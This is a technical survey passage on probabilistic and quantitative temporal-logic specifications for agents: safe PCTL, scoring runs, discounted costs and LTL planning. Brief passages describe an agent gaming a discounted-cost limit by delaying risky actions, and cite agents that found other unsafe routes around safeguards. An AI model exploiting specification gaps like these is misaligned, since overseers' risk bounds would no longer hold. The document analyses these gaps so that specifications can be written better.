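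Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, work directly with MDPs, where a formula holds if it holds under every policy. Their live formulas are the negations of their safe ones, which makes them closer to co-safety properties in the terminology used here. The classes are meant for abstraction, which replaces a detailed model with a coarse one. If the coarse model simulates the detailed one and satisfies a safe formula, the detailed one satisfies it too.

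Their safe fragment allows strict bounds, and they point out that a finite set of runs is then not always enough to show a violation. For example, a chain can violate "below 1" by reaching a state with probability 1, even though no finite set of its runs has a total probability of 1. They therefore accept a small MDP, possibly with loops, as a counterexample. They call the fragment with only "at most" bounds weak safety.

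The definition by finite-depth trees is the most useful of these for testing an agent, because it corresponds to what a finite counterexample can show. The simulation-based classes are more useful for replacing a large model with a smaller one.

### Finding a policy for a nested safety requirement

So far the policy was given. Ohlmann and colleagues instead look for a policy that satisfies a formula in continuing PCTL (CPCTL), their name for a part of safe PCTL. CPCTL leaves out "or" and "next", and in "a weak until b" it requires a to still hold when b becomes true, but it allows one probability requirement inside another.

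Such nesting can express the objection to tossing a coin once at the start and then following always-quick or always-careful. A plain bound on F cannot distinguish this policy from the memoryless policy that mixes "careful" and "quick" at every step, but the two differ on the requirement "with probability at least 0.98, the agent only ever visits states from which F has probability at most 2%". The memoryless policy meets it, because the probability of reaching F stays at 2% while the agent is in W, and 98% of runs never reach F. The single-toss policy fails it if the state records the result of the toss. Runs committed to always-quick then violate the inner condition immediately, so only about 64% of runs satisfy that condition throughout.

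Minimising the plain risk does not solve the nested problem either. In one of the paper's examples, a nested requirement has a threshold of 7/12 at both levels. The policy most likely to avoid the bad state does so with probability 3/4, but it remains among acceptable states with probability only 1/2. A different policy remains among acceptable states with probability 2/3 and meets the requirement.

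The method turns the formula into local conditions. It marks each condition in the formula true or false in each state, and adds a claimed lower bound on the probability of each temporal event. At each step the policy chooses a distribution over actions and the claims for each possible next state. While an event such as "never F" is undecided, its claim may not exceed the probability-weighted average of its claims at the next step. Under always-careful, the claim for "never F" in W can be 0.98, because that average is 0.10 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 + 0.899 × 0.98 = 0.98102. The paper proves that if every reachable state satisfies such local conditions, all the claims are true.

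This local condition works for safety because a run that postpones the outcome forever does not violate the safety property. It would fail for "eventually D". Always-wait could be assigned probability 1 in W forever, even though it never reaches D, because the probability assigned to W only has to match the one assigned to W a step later.

CPCTL-VI is a value iteration algorithm. It starts from the policies that can keep the right labels forever with probability 1 and works backwards. For each state, it keeps a set of achievable combinations of bounds, since raising one probability may lower another. Some policy achieves every combination it finds, even if we stop the algorithm early. The policy may need randomness, and also memory to track its current claims.

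The algorithm is guaranteed to find a suitable policy in finitely many rounds, whenever one exists, only under a further assumption, the generalised Slater assumption. This is the assumption that some policy would still satisfy the formula if every probability threshold in it were slightly higher. A formula with a threshold of 1 cannot meet it, because no probability exceeds 1. The published loop also does not stop if no suitable policy exists, so a long run without an answer does not show that the requirement is impossible.

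Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small grids in which a robot may slip towards unsafe edges. The inner threshold was 0.6, and the aim was to maximise the probability of staying in states that met it. On the first grid, the best policy went through the right-hand corridor, which had a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge than the left-hand corridor but a lower probability of entering a high-risk state. The researchers had no other algorithm to compare theirs with, so the tests show only that it can run on problems of this size.

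CPCTL cannot express a requirement that the agent finish anything. For the file agent, the policy of always waiting satisfies every CPCTL formula consistent with the label W, so specifying a useful policy takes a progress requirement from outside CPCTL.

It is unknown whether an algorithm can decide, for every safe PCTL formula, whether some policy with memory and randomness satisfies it. The same problem is open for full PCTL and undecidable for some slightly richer logics. If policies must be deterministic and memoryless, the problem is NP-complete, even for full PCTL. For the co-safe fragment, Song, Feng and Zhang (2015) gave a triply exponential-time algorithm that allows memory and randomness.

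## Classifying requirements that score each run

The requirements so far sort runs into those that satisfy them and those that don't. Engineers often want a number for each run instead, such as its response time, energy use or total reward. A quantitative property is a function that assigns such a number to every trace. An ordinary property is the special case whose only values are 0 for violation and 1 for satisfaction.

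*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) defined safety and liveness for functions that assign a value to each trace, and Boker and colleagues extended the theory to automata that compute these values. The definitions depend on which false claims of the form "the value of this trace is at least v" can be refuted from a finite prefix of the trace.

### Safe, co-safe and live scores

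Let Φ(w) be the value of the trace w, and let uw′ be the trace that starts with the prefix u and continues with w′. For a given u, sup Φ(uw′) is the least upper bound on the values that are still possible after u, and inf Φ(uw′) is the greatest lower bound. For numerical values, the definitions are:

- Φ is safe if, for every trace w and value v with Φ(w) < v, some prefix u of w has sup Φ(uw′) < v.
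- Φ is co-safe if, for every trace w and value v with Φ(w) > v, some prefix u of w has inf Φ(uw′) > v.
- Φ is live if every trace w that scores below the highest value has some v > Φ(w) such that sup Φ(uw′) ≥ v for every prefix u of w.
- Φ is co-live if every trace w that scores above the lowest value has some v < Φ(w) such that inf Φ(uw′) ≤ v for every prefix u of w.

If a score is safe, every false claim that a trace's value is at least v is refuted by some finite prefix of that trace. If it is live, every trace whose value is below the highest has at least one such false claim that no prefix refutes. With only the values 0 and 1, these are the ordinary definitions of safety and liveness. The general definitions also allow values that cannot be compared with one another, so they use "not at least v" instead of "below v".

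A simpler test works for numerical scores. Φ is safe exactly when, for every v, "the value is at least v" is an ordinary safety property.

The words "at least" matter here, much as "at most" did for probabilities. Suppose a run of the file agent scores 0.99ᵏ if it finishes on step k, and 0 if it never finishes. The trace W W W… scores 0, but no prefix refutes the claim that it scores above 0, because the agent could still finish later. The first 68 steps do refute the claim that it scores at least 0.5, because a run that finishes on step 69 or later scores at most 0.99⁶⁹, which is below 0.5.

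These definitions treat higher values as better. For a cost, the useful claims are upper limits such as "at most 10 seconds", so a cost is co-safe if every violation of such a limit can be detected from a finite prefix of the run. Reversing the order of the values makes the same cost safe.

### Minimal, maximal and average response time

Suppose a server's trace consists of requests, grants, clock ticks and other events. So far, the server has granted one request after three ticks and another after one tick. The table shows what this prefix determines about three scores.

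| Score of the whole trace | Values still possible | A claim that the prefix refutes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal response time | 0 or 1 | "at least 2" | safe and co-live |
| Maximal response time | 3 or more, including ∞ | "at most 2" | co-safe and live |
| Average response time | anything from 0 to ∞ | none | live and co-live |

The maximal response time is live because the next request may wait forever, which makes the value infinite. The minimal response time is co-live because the server may grant the next request immediately. The average response time is both live and co-live, because one request that waits forever makes it infinite and an endless series of immediate grants brings it down to 0.

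A score is prefix-independent if adding a finite prefix to a trace never changes the score. Every prefix-independent score is live and co-live, since the same values are possible after every prefix. Boker and colleagues call average response time prefix-independent, but this is true only for traces with infinitely many requests. If a trace's only request waits one tick, the average is 1, and adding an earlier request that waits three ticks raises it to 2. The average is still live and co-live, because the two continuations above work after any prefix.

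A score is safe exactly when we can calculate it by giving each finite prefix a number and taking the greatest lower bound of those numbers along the trace. For the minimal response time, each prefix's number is the most recent completed response time, or infinity while a request is pending. The same holds for co-safe scores, with the least upper bound instead. Some useful scores fit neither pattern, such as the lowest response time after ignoring finitely many outliers.

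### The safety closure of a score

The safety closure raises each trace's value by as little as possible to make the score safe:

SafetyCl(Φ)(w) = inf over prefixes u of w of [sup over continuations w′ of Φ(uw′)].

A score's closure on a trace is the limit, as the prefix grows, of the best value still possible after each prefix. These values never rise, since a longer prefix leaves fewer continuations. A score is safe exactly when it equals its closure. It is live exactly when its closure is higher than the score on every trace that scores below the highest value.

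Boker and colleagues prove that every score Φ is, on each trace, the minimum of its closure and a live score Ψ. The score Ψ equals Φ on traces where the closure differs from Φ, and takes the highest value on all other traces.

For example, let a run of the file agent score 0 if it ever erases a file, 2 if it finishes without erasing one, and 1 if it does neither.

| Trace | Score Φ | Safety closure | Live part Ψ |
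|---|---|---|---|
| W W D D D… | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| W W W W W… | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| W W F F F… | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The closure gives W W W… a 2 because the agent could still finish after any number of steps. The lower value in the last two columns is the original score. The construction always works because Ψ is never below Φ, so the closure of Ψ is never below the closure of Φ. Wherever Ψ is below the highest value, it equals Φ and is therefore below both closures.

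The closure is the useful part of the decomposition because a finite prefix can refute false claims about it. As in the PCTL decomposition, the live part alone does not measure progress, since the run that erases a file gets the highest value. Splitting a score into simpler-looking parts also does not make it easier to check. If there are at least two possible observations, every score, even "F never happens", is the minimum of two live scores. One gives the highest value to every trace that ends in W forever, the other gives it to every trace that ends in D forever, and both agree with the original score elsewhere.

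### Earlier definitions

Boker and colleagues compare their definitions with three earlier ones.

Weiner and others (2013) defined safety for costs of finite words, using a fixed limit v. They call a score v-safe if every word that costs at least v has a prefix whose extensions all cost at least v, and safe if it is v-safe for some v. Checking v-safety is undecidable for the nondeterministic automata they studied. The newer definition covers every limit, and checking it is decidable for all the common types of automaton discussed below.

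Li, Droste and Lei (2017) defined safety using a closure, and their safe scores are the same as those above. Their definition of liveness is weaker because it requires only that the closure is always above the lowest value. Suppose scores range from 0 to 2, and a trace scores 1 if it starts with W and 2 otherwise. This score is both safe and live by their definitions, even though the first letter alone determines it. By the newer definitions it is safe but not live, and the only score that is both gives every trace the highest value.

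Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2022) asked whether a prefix can rule out each higher value individually, rather than all values from v upwards at once. Suppose a run of the file agent scores the number of the step on which it first reaches D, or 0 if it never does. On W W W…, a long enough prefix rules out a score of exactly 7, and the same holds for any other positive number. But no prefix rules out a score of at least 7, because the agent may still reach D later. The score is therefore safe by their definition but not by the newer one. Their definition of liveness is stricter, because every higher value must remain possible after every prefix. Because these definitions count more scores as safe and fewer as live, scores cannot in general be decomposed into a safety part and a liveness part.

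The newer definitions seem better for enforcing a limit, because a limit is a claim about all values beyond it.

### Automata that compute a score

To check a score by machine, we need a finite description of it. One such description is a quantitative automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a trace and has a number, called a weight, on each transition. A value function turns the infinite sequence of weights into one value. A nondeterministic automaton may read the same trace along several paths, in which case the trace's value is the least upper bound of the paths' values.

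The common value functions are:

- Inf and Sup, the lowest and highest weight;
- LimInf and LimSup, the lowest and highest weight that occurs infinitely often;
- LimInfAvg and LimSupAvg, the long-run average, with two versions because the running average may never settle;
- DSum, the discounted sum, which multiplies each weight by a power of a number below 1.

The same transitions can be scored with several value functions. *QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) models the power consumption of a device that can be on or off. If the device alternates between on and off forever, its minimum consumption is 0 and its long-run average is 1.

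Boker and colleagues give the example of a device that can fail, scored by its long-term maximum consumption, a LimSup value. This score is neither safe nor live. They construct its safety closure by computing the highest value still achievable from each state. The live part gives the consumption as if the device never failed.

*Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar device, with a high-power and a low-power mode, whose score is neither safe nor live. The score is the device's long-run average consumption. Staying in high power forever gives 6, the highest possible value. Staying in low power forever gives 2, but the closure of that trace is 4, so after enough low-power steps the device can no longer average 6 but could still average 4. The score is not safe because no finite prefix of this trace refutes the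 false claim that its value is at least 3, although a finite prefix does refute "at least 5". The score is not live because, if the device goes on to average 4 after those low-power steps, the value of the resulting trace equals its closure and is still below 6.

The next table lists the computational complexity of the main questions about nondeterministic automata. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and all known algorithms for them can take exponential time.

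| Question or task | Inf | Sup, LimInf, LimSup | Long-run averages | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does some trace score at least v? | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does every trace score at least v? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | open |
| Do two automata give the same scores? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | open |
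| Construct the closure and the live part | constant time | polynomial time | polynomial time | constant time |
| Is the score safe? | always | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential space | always |
| Is the score live? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

All of these take polynomial time if the automaton is deterministic.

For long-run averages, no algorithm can decide in general whether an automaton matches its closure, which would be the direct way to check safety. Boker and colleagues instead reduce the question to whether an automaton gives every trace the same value, which is decidable. Liveness can be checked in the same way, because an automaton's score is live exactly when its closure gives every trace the highest value.

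### What QuAK automates

QuAK (Quantitative Automata Kit) is a program that answers these questions for every listed value function except the discounted sum. It also computes closures and decompositions. The 2025 version can return a trace as evidence for many of its answers. For the two-mode device, it reports that the score is not safe and returns the trace that stays in low power forever.

The safety check for long-run averages may be slow on large nondeterministic automata because it relies on the same-value check. Chalupa and colleagues tested the same-value check for long-run averages on 1,000 random automata with up to 100 states, and many of the checks exceeded the 100-second limit. The checks that finished were on automata that were either deterministic or had an unusually simple structure.

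QuAK can also monitor a deterministic automaton while a system runs, by tracking the highest and lowest values still achievable. For long-run averages, it can report the running average instead. In tests on a simulated drone, the running average measured how abruptly the controller changed its commands. For one controller, smoothing the drone's path reduced this average from 12.83 to 0.15 and energy consumption from 9.95 to 3.40. The running average describes the observed flights but does not bound the long-run average, which the rest of the run could still change.

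### Why discounting makes a score safe

A discounted sum has the opposite behaviour, because a long prefix settles almost all of it. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 on every step, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. After n steps, the remaining rewards can add at most

0.99ⁿ × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100 × 0.99ⁿ.

This falls below 0.01 at n = 917, so after 917 steps we know the total to within 0.01, whatever the agent does afterwards. If the claim that the total is at least 50 is false, we can therefore refute it after finitely many steps. The same is true of the claim that the total is at most 50, so the score is both safe and co-safe.

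Boker and colleagues call a score discounting if, for every margin of error, there is a number of steps after which the values still possible on any trace lie within that margin of each other. They prove that, when the values are real numbers in a bounded range, a score is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe. A score that is both must be discounting because safety makes its upper bounds converge to its value on each trace, and co-safety does the same for its lower bounds. Since there are only finitely many possible observations, a single number of steps then works for all traces.

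Discounting can turn a liveness requirement into a safety one. No prefix refutes "D eventually happens", but if finishing on step k scores 0.99ᵏ, requiring a score of at least 0.5 is the same as requiring the agent to meet a deadline of 68 steps.

A finite prefix does not affect a long-run average. If the file agent gets 1 for each step in D and 0 for every other step, its average can still be anything from 0 to 1 after a million steps in W. A single step in D does not determine the average either, because the definitions also cover traces that leave D.

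### From the score of a run to the score of a policy

All of these definitions apply to one trace, but a stochastic agent with a fixed policy produces a distribution over traces. We therefore need a rule that combines the scores of all its traces into one number.

*Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) adds this rule as an extra layer. A quantitative language automaton has a quantitative automaton that scores each trace and an aggregator that combines the scores. The aggregator can take the worst or best score over a set of traces, or the expected score over a distribution of traces. The distribution can come from a finite Markov chain, such as an MDP under a fixed policy.

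Probability is a special case of expectation. If a trace scores 1 when it contains F and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the probability of ever reaching F, which is 0.0099 under the always-careful policy. The worst-case aggregator gives 1 for the same policy because it does not weight traces by their probability.

If the automaton is deterministic, we can compute the expected score in polynomial time. The same is true if the automaton chooses among its paths at random and averages over them. If a nondeterministic automaton picks the best path for each trace, the problem is PSPACE-complete for Inf, Sup, LimInf and LimSup, undecidable for long-run averages and open for discounted sums.

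Expected scores can rank policies differently from probabilities. If the file agent scores 0.99ᵏ for finishing on step k and 0 for never finishing, the expected score x of always-careful satisfies x = 0.99 × (0.10 + 0.899x), so x ≈ 0.900. Always-quick has a higher expected score, 0.943, because it finishes sooner, even though it is less likely to finish at all (96.15% against 99.01%).

The decomposition into a safe and a live part does not carry over to expectations either. With the score of 0, 1 or 2 from above, an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between always-wait and always-careful has an expected score of 1.490. The closure has an expected value of 1.990 and the live part 1.5, so even the smaller of the two is higher than the expected score. As with probabilities, the two parts can fall short on different runs, so anyone who checks them separately may accept a policy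 whose overall score is too low.

A finite prefix of the probabilistic tree is still enough to refute a false bound on an expected discounted sum. The first 917 steps determine the total of every trace to within 0.01, so the first 917 levels of the tree determine the expected total to within 0.01. Both "at least v" and "at most v" are therefore safety properties of trees, unlike "eventually D, with probability at least 0.99".

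### A discounted-cost limit is not a probability limit

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit. The costs are often discounted, and a limit on expected discounted cost is not a limit on the probability of a violation, even if each violation has a cost of 1.

Suppose a policy is certain to violate the requirement on step 1,000 and at no other time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted number of violations is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The policy meets a limit of 0.01 even though its probability of a violation is 1.

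Henzinger and colleagues give an example in which discounting hides violations completely. They use a discounted sum to measure how far a server's trace is from a safety property that forbids a second request before a grant. The distance halves with each step before the first violation. Every trace with two requests in a row violates the property, but the best-case distance over the set of all such traces is 0, because the first violation can come arbitrarily late.

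The file agent can exploit discounting by waiting. If reaching F has a cost of 1, the expected discounted cost is 0.0090 under always-careful and 0.0377 under always-quick, so only always-careful meets a limit of 0.01. But if the agent waits for 133 steps and then follows always-quick, its expected discounted cost falls to 0.0099, which meets the limit even though the probability that it erases a file is still 3.85%.

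A learner that also discounts its rewards would have little reason to do this, since the delay reduces its expected reward for finishing from 0.943 to 0.248. The danger is greater in tasks where violations come late anyway, such as when a component wears out or an error matters only at the end of a long job.

The discounted cost of a first violation equals the probability of a violation in a modified process, where the run has a 1% chance of ending before each step. That probability cannot exceed the true probability of a violation, so a low discounted cost does not show that the true probability is low.

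We can still derive a guarantee for a limited number of steps. Any violation within the first n steps has a discounted cost of at least 0.99ⁿ, so the probability of one is at most the expected cost divided by 0.99ⁿ. Guaranteeing at most a 1% probability over 100 steps requires an expected cost limit of about 0.0037. Over 1,000 steps, the limit must be about 0.0000004, which is probably too small to estimate reliably from sampled runs.

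The simplest remedy is not to discount the cost. If the first violation has cost 1 and later ones have cost 0, the expected total cost equals the probability of a violation. If every violation has cost 1, the expected total is at least that probability, so a limit on the expected total also limits the probability.

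## Writing tasks and prohibitions in temporal logic so that a finite run decides them

A task such as "take a backup, then finish the job" is either done or not done, so it doesn't need a score. The usual notation for such tasks is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine conditions on single states using "and", "or", "not", "next" and the four temporal operators from the first section, and these can be nested. An LTL formula describes a single trace, so it contains no probability bounds, unlike a PCTL formula. Any bound is stated outside the formula, as in "the trace satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.98".

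### Recognising safety from the syntax

In two fragments of LTL, the form of a formula guarantees that a finite run can show it to be true (in one fragment) or false (in the other). Both fragments allow "not" only in front of conditions on single states.

- Syntactically safe formulas may use "next", "always" and "weak until", but not "eventually" or "until".
- Syntactically co-safe formulas may use "next", "eventually" and "until", but not "always" or "weak until".

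We may have to rewrite a formula before applying these rules. For example, "not eventually F" can be rewritten as "always not F", which is in the safe fragment. Implications also need rewriting because they contain an implicit negation. "If D eventually happens, B eventually happens" means "always not D, or eventually B", which is in neither fragment, although the original formula uses only "eventually".

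Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, proves that every syntactically safe formula is a safety property by showing that each permitted operator preserves safety. For "or", suppose that f and g are safe and that a trace has no bad prefix for "f or g". Every prefix then has a continuation that satisfies f or one that satisfies g. For one of the two formulas, say f, infinitely many prefixes have a satisfying continuation. All prefixes then have one, because a continuation of a long prefix also continues the shorter ones. Since f is safe, the trace satisfies f and therefore "f or g". Negating a syntactically co-safe formula gives a syntactically safe one, so every syntactically co-safe formula is a co-safety property.

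A formula can express a safety property without having this form. "Never F, or D both eventually happens and never happens" contains "eventually", but its second half is contradictory, so the formula means "never F". Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, but checking whether it has this form is trivial.

### Prefixes that explain a violation

The contradictory formula also causes trouble for a tool that looks for violations. W F is a bad prefix for it, but confirming this requires noticing the contradiction. The negated formula requires that F happens and that D either happens or never happens. The condition on D is always true, but no finite prefix of W F F F… establishes which alternative holds.

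Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it establishes the negated formula piece by piece. To test this, we list at each position the parts of the negated formula that must hold from there. An "until" must either be fulfilled at that position or carried to the next one. The prefix is informative if the list is empty after the last position. The test takes time proportional to the prefix length times the formula length.

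They use this to divide safety formulas into three levels:

- A formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative, as with "never F".
- It is accidentally safe if every violating trace has an informative bad prefix but some bad prefixes are not informative.
- It is pathologically safe if some violating trace has no informative prefix at all, as with the contradictory formula above.

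The formula "always (p, or next q and next not q)" is accidentally safe. A single state without p already violates it, but the prefix becomes informative only one step later. Syntactically safe formulas are never pathologically safe, so a monitor that looks for informative prefixes will catch every violation, though it may catch some too late to block an irreversible action.

### From a formula to a policy

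For a co-safe formula and a known MDP, planning takes four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace one label at a time and accepts exactly the good prefixes. Once it accepts, it accepts forever.
2. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton. Each product state pairs an MDP state with an automaton state. When the agent moves, the automaton reads the new state's label and moves too. The transition probabilities stay the same.
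3. Compute the maximum probability of reaching an accepting pair, for example by value iteration.
4. Read off the best action for each pair. In the original MDP this is a policy with finite memory, and the memory is the automaton's current state.

For a safe formula, the automaton accepts the bad prefixes instead. We compute the minimum probability of reaching an accepting pair and subtract it from 1. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) uses the same product for both cases, but swaps the terms "good prefix" and "bad prefix". *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) still uses this construction to turn co-safe tasks into reachability problems.

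Kupferman and Vardi prove that the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. In their example, a sequence of n-bit strings is followed by a marker and then one more string, which must match one of the earlier ones. By the time the marker arrives, a deterministic automaton must have recorded which of the 2ⁿ possible strings have occurred, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of such strings. The LTL formula for this condition is only about n² long.

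For systems without probabilities, a nondeterministic automaton that accepts at least one bad prefix of each violating trace avoids one of the two exponentials. The right transition in such an automaton may depend on what comes later in the trace. The automaton therefore doesn't work directly in the product with an MDP, because a policy would have to choose the transition before the random outcomes are known.

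Ordinary tasks need far fewer automaton states than the worst case. Visiting n rooms in any order takes 2ⁿ states, one for each set of rooms already visited, so three rooms need eight.

### A backup before the job is done

Suppose the file agent must take a backup before it finishes and must never erase a file. We give it a fourth action, "back up", and a fourth state, B, which it enters when it completes a backup. Let "back up" lead to B with probability 0.90, to F with probability 0.002 (the backup overwrites a file) and to W otherwise. These numbers are invented. Each action has the same probabilities in B as in W, so an unfinished careful step from B leads to W.

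The requirement is "(not D until B) and (not F until D)". Since D is final, "not F until D" is enough to rule out a deletion in any run that finishes. The automaton has four states.

| Automaton state | After reading W | After reading B | After reading D | After reading F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no backup | no backup | backup | failed | failed |
| backup | backup | backup | accepted | failed |
| accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
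| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The product has 16 pairs, but the agent can reach only six: (W, no backup), (B, backup), (W, backup), (D, accepted), (D, failed) and (F, failed). It reaches (D, failed) if it finishes without a backup.

Once there is a backup, the best action is "careful", which succeeds with probability y = 0.10/0.101 ≈ 0.9901. Before that, the best action is "back up", because "careful" and "quick" might finish the job too early. The probability x of success from the start therefore satisfies

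x = 0.90y + 0.098x, so x = (0.90/0.902) × 0.9901 ≈ 0.9879.

The best policy repeats the backup action until it has a backup, then is careful from then on. It meets the requirement in 98.79% of runs, compared with 99.01% for the always-careful policy on the original task without a backup.

This policy needs memory because it takes different actions in W before and after the backup. A deterministic policy without memory must always choose "back up" in W, since it would otherwise never reach B. The best such policy is careful in B, but whenever a careful step leaves the job unfinished, it makes another backup. These extra backups reduce the probability of success to 96.9%.

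The corresponding safe formula is "never F, and not D weak until B". Its automaton needs only the states "no backup", "backup" and "failed", because the prohibition still applies after the job is finished. The minimum probability of failure is 0, which the agent achieves by waiting forever. Under the policy above, the probability of failure is 1.21%.

### Robots with tasks they may not be able to finish

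Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2014), in *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, used the product to direct a mobile robot in a computer science building in Birmingham. They minimised the expected distance travelled before the task was complete, which makes sense only if the robot can complete it with probability 1. The robot could end up in the wrong place. For example, a move from location v13 to v11 succeeded with probability 0.85 and otherwise ended at v12 or v14.

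New tasks arrived while the robot was moving. The planner combined each new task's automaton with the existing product, starting from the current state, so it preserved the robot's progress and left out completed tasks. With three tasks added in turn, the product never exceeded 110 states and each new plan took at most 0.06 seconds. Planning for all three from the start required 394 states and 0.29 seconds. When an obstacle diverted the robot to v12, the robot didn't need a new plan because the policy already had an action for that location.

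The task "eventually (v9 and eventually v14)" requires the robot to visit v14 after v9 but lets it pass through v14 beforehand too. To forbid the earlier visit, the task has to be "(not v14 until v9) and eventually v14".

A closed door may make a robot's task impossible. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) therefore ranks three objectives. The policy first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises expected progress towards completing it, and then minimises expected cost. Minimising cost alone could favour making the task impossible as quickly as possible, because the robot could then stop.

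The distance to an accepting state in the automaton measures progress. Each step adds 1 divided by the number of labels that trigger it, on the assumption that a step with more labels is easier to achieve. In the backup example, every useful step has one label, so the distance is 2 at the start, 1 after the backup and 0 on completion. The "failed" state gets the largest possible distance, the number of automaton states, which is 4 here.

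In their simulated office, the robot had to visit three rooms without entering a location that might block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. A shortcut had a 0.2 probability of leading to the forbidden location, so the policy took a detour. It completed the task with probability 0.729, the probability that all three doors were open. The expected time was 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.42 for failed runs, in which the robot travelled a shorter distance. The model had 10,206 states and the trimmed product had 21,222. Computing the policy took about nine minutes, almost all on the second and third objectives.

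The progress measure is rough. It counts combinations of labels that cannot occur, such as being in two rooms at once, and does not weight rooms by importance. It also cannot increase after a prohibition is broken, so once a robot enters the forbidden location too early, the policy has no incentive to visit the remaining rooms.

*Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes) replaces the three separate optimisations with a single value iteration that uses each lower-priority objective only to break ties. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose success probabilities and travel times come from the robot's own data for each time of day. Robots used the model for more than eight months in total, which shows that the method is practical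 but not whether tasks succeeded as often as the model predicted.

Changing the task is another option. In *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska let the user assign a cost to each change to a co-safe formula, and trade that cost against a higher probability of success.

### Finite traces and language-model planners

Dantas and colleagues treat plans as finite sequences, so they evaluate them with LTL on finite traces (LTLf). The operators work as before, except that the trace has a last position. "Always a" requires a only up to that position, and "next a" is false there. Every formula is then either true or false of every finite trace, including "a grant eventually follows every request", which no finite prefix can prove or refute in ordinary LTL.

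If a finite trace satisfies a syntactically co-safe formula in LTLf, every infinite continuation satisfies it in LTL. This isn't true of other formulas, such as "never F", which W W satisfies in LTLf but W W F does not. Planning with LTLf therefore requires knowing when the run ends. If we cut off always-careful's runs after ten steps, "never F" fails in 0.65% of them, but the agent would erase a file in 0.99% of complete runs.

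For language-model planners, writing the formula may be harder than checking it. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. This is only indirect evidence about temporal formulas, because PDDL is not LTL. In either language, a proof about a mistranslated requirement does not show that the intended requirement holds.

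The survey by Dantas and colleagues also has an example of why the task and the prohibition should be judged together. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, the safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. The agents often found other unsafe routes. Most of the survey's main claims have its lowest certainty rating, so further studies may change these figures considerably.

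### Recurring duties and lapsing prohibitions

One common mistake is to force a recurring duty into a co-safe formula. "Keep making backups" means "always eventually B", which has no good prefixes. A designer whose tool accepts only co-safe formulas might write "eventually B" or list a fixed number of backups. The automaton then accepts after the last required backup, and making more does not increase the policy's probability of satisfying the formula.

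Representing a duty that recurs forever requires an automaton that accepts or rejects a run based on what happens infinitely often. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such automata to plan for full LTL, including for robots whose transition probabilities are partly unknown. Whether an agent can learn such goals from samples is a separate question.

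The duty can instead have a deadline. Sistla's example, that every request must receive a resource within two steps, is a safety property. However, if each backup attempt independently fails with probability 0.1, the agent will almost surely fail three times in a row at some point. The probability of always meeting a three-step deadline is then 0, so the requirement must also apply only for a limited time.

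The opposite mistake is to write a prohibition that lapses once the task is complete. In the 2014 robot experiment, one task was "not v8 until v0", where v8 stood for an unsafe area such as a crowd. Once the robot reached v0, the planner dropped both the task and its prohibition. This did no harm in the experiment because v0 was the last place to visit. If another task had remained, the robot could have gone through v8.

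The file agent's formula has the same weakness if D is no longer final. Suppose that after finishing, the agent can either stop or clear out temporary files, which erases a wanted file with probability 0.05. "Not F until D" is already satisfied by then, so the planner assigns both choices the same probability, 98.79%. But the probability of finishing with a backup and never erasing a wanted file is 98.79% if the agent stops and 93.85% if it clears out the files. To make the planner choose to stop, we have to keep "never F" as a separate safety formula with its own automaton, and maximise the probability that the agent completes the task and never violates the prohibition, even afterwards.

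## Setting the period over which a risk bound must hold

A prohibition that still applies after the task ends holds for as long as the agent runs, and each further step can increase the probability of a violation. A bound such as "at most 2%" is therefore incomplete unless we say how many steps, jobs or copies of the agent it covers.

### How per-step risk accumulates

The per-step risk is the probability of a violation at the next step, given none so far. If the risks at the first n steps are r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the agent gets through all of them without a violation with probability

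(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

The steps don't have to be independent, because each step's risk is conditional on no earlier violation. If every risk equals p, the probability of a violation within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A per-step risk of 0.0001 gives a probability of about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000.

The original file agent stops after one job. Suppose that it instead starts a new job whenever it reaches D, while F remains final.

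| Policy | Deletion within 1 job | Within 10 jobs | Within 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| always-careful | 0.99% | 9.5% | 63% |
| always-quick | 3.85% | 32% | 98% |

Always-careful meets a 2% bound over two jobs (1.97%) but not over three (2.94%).

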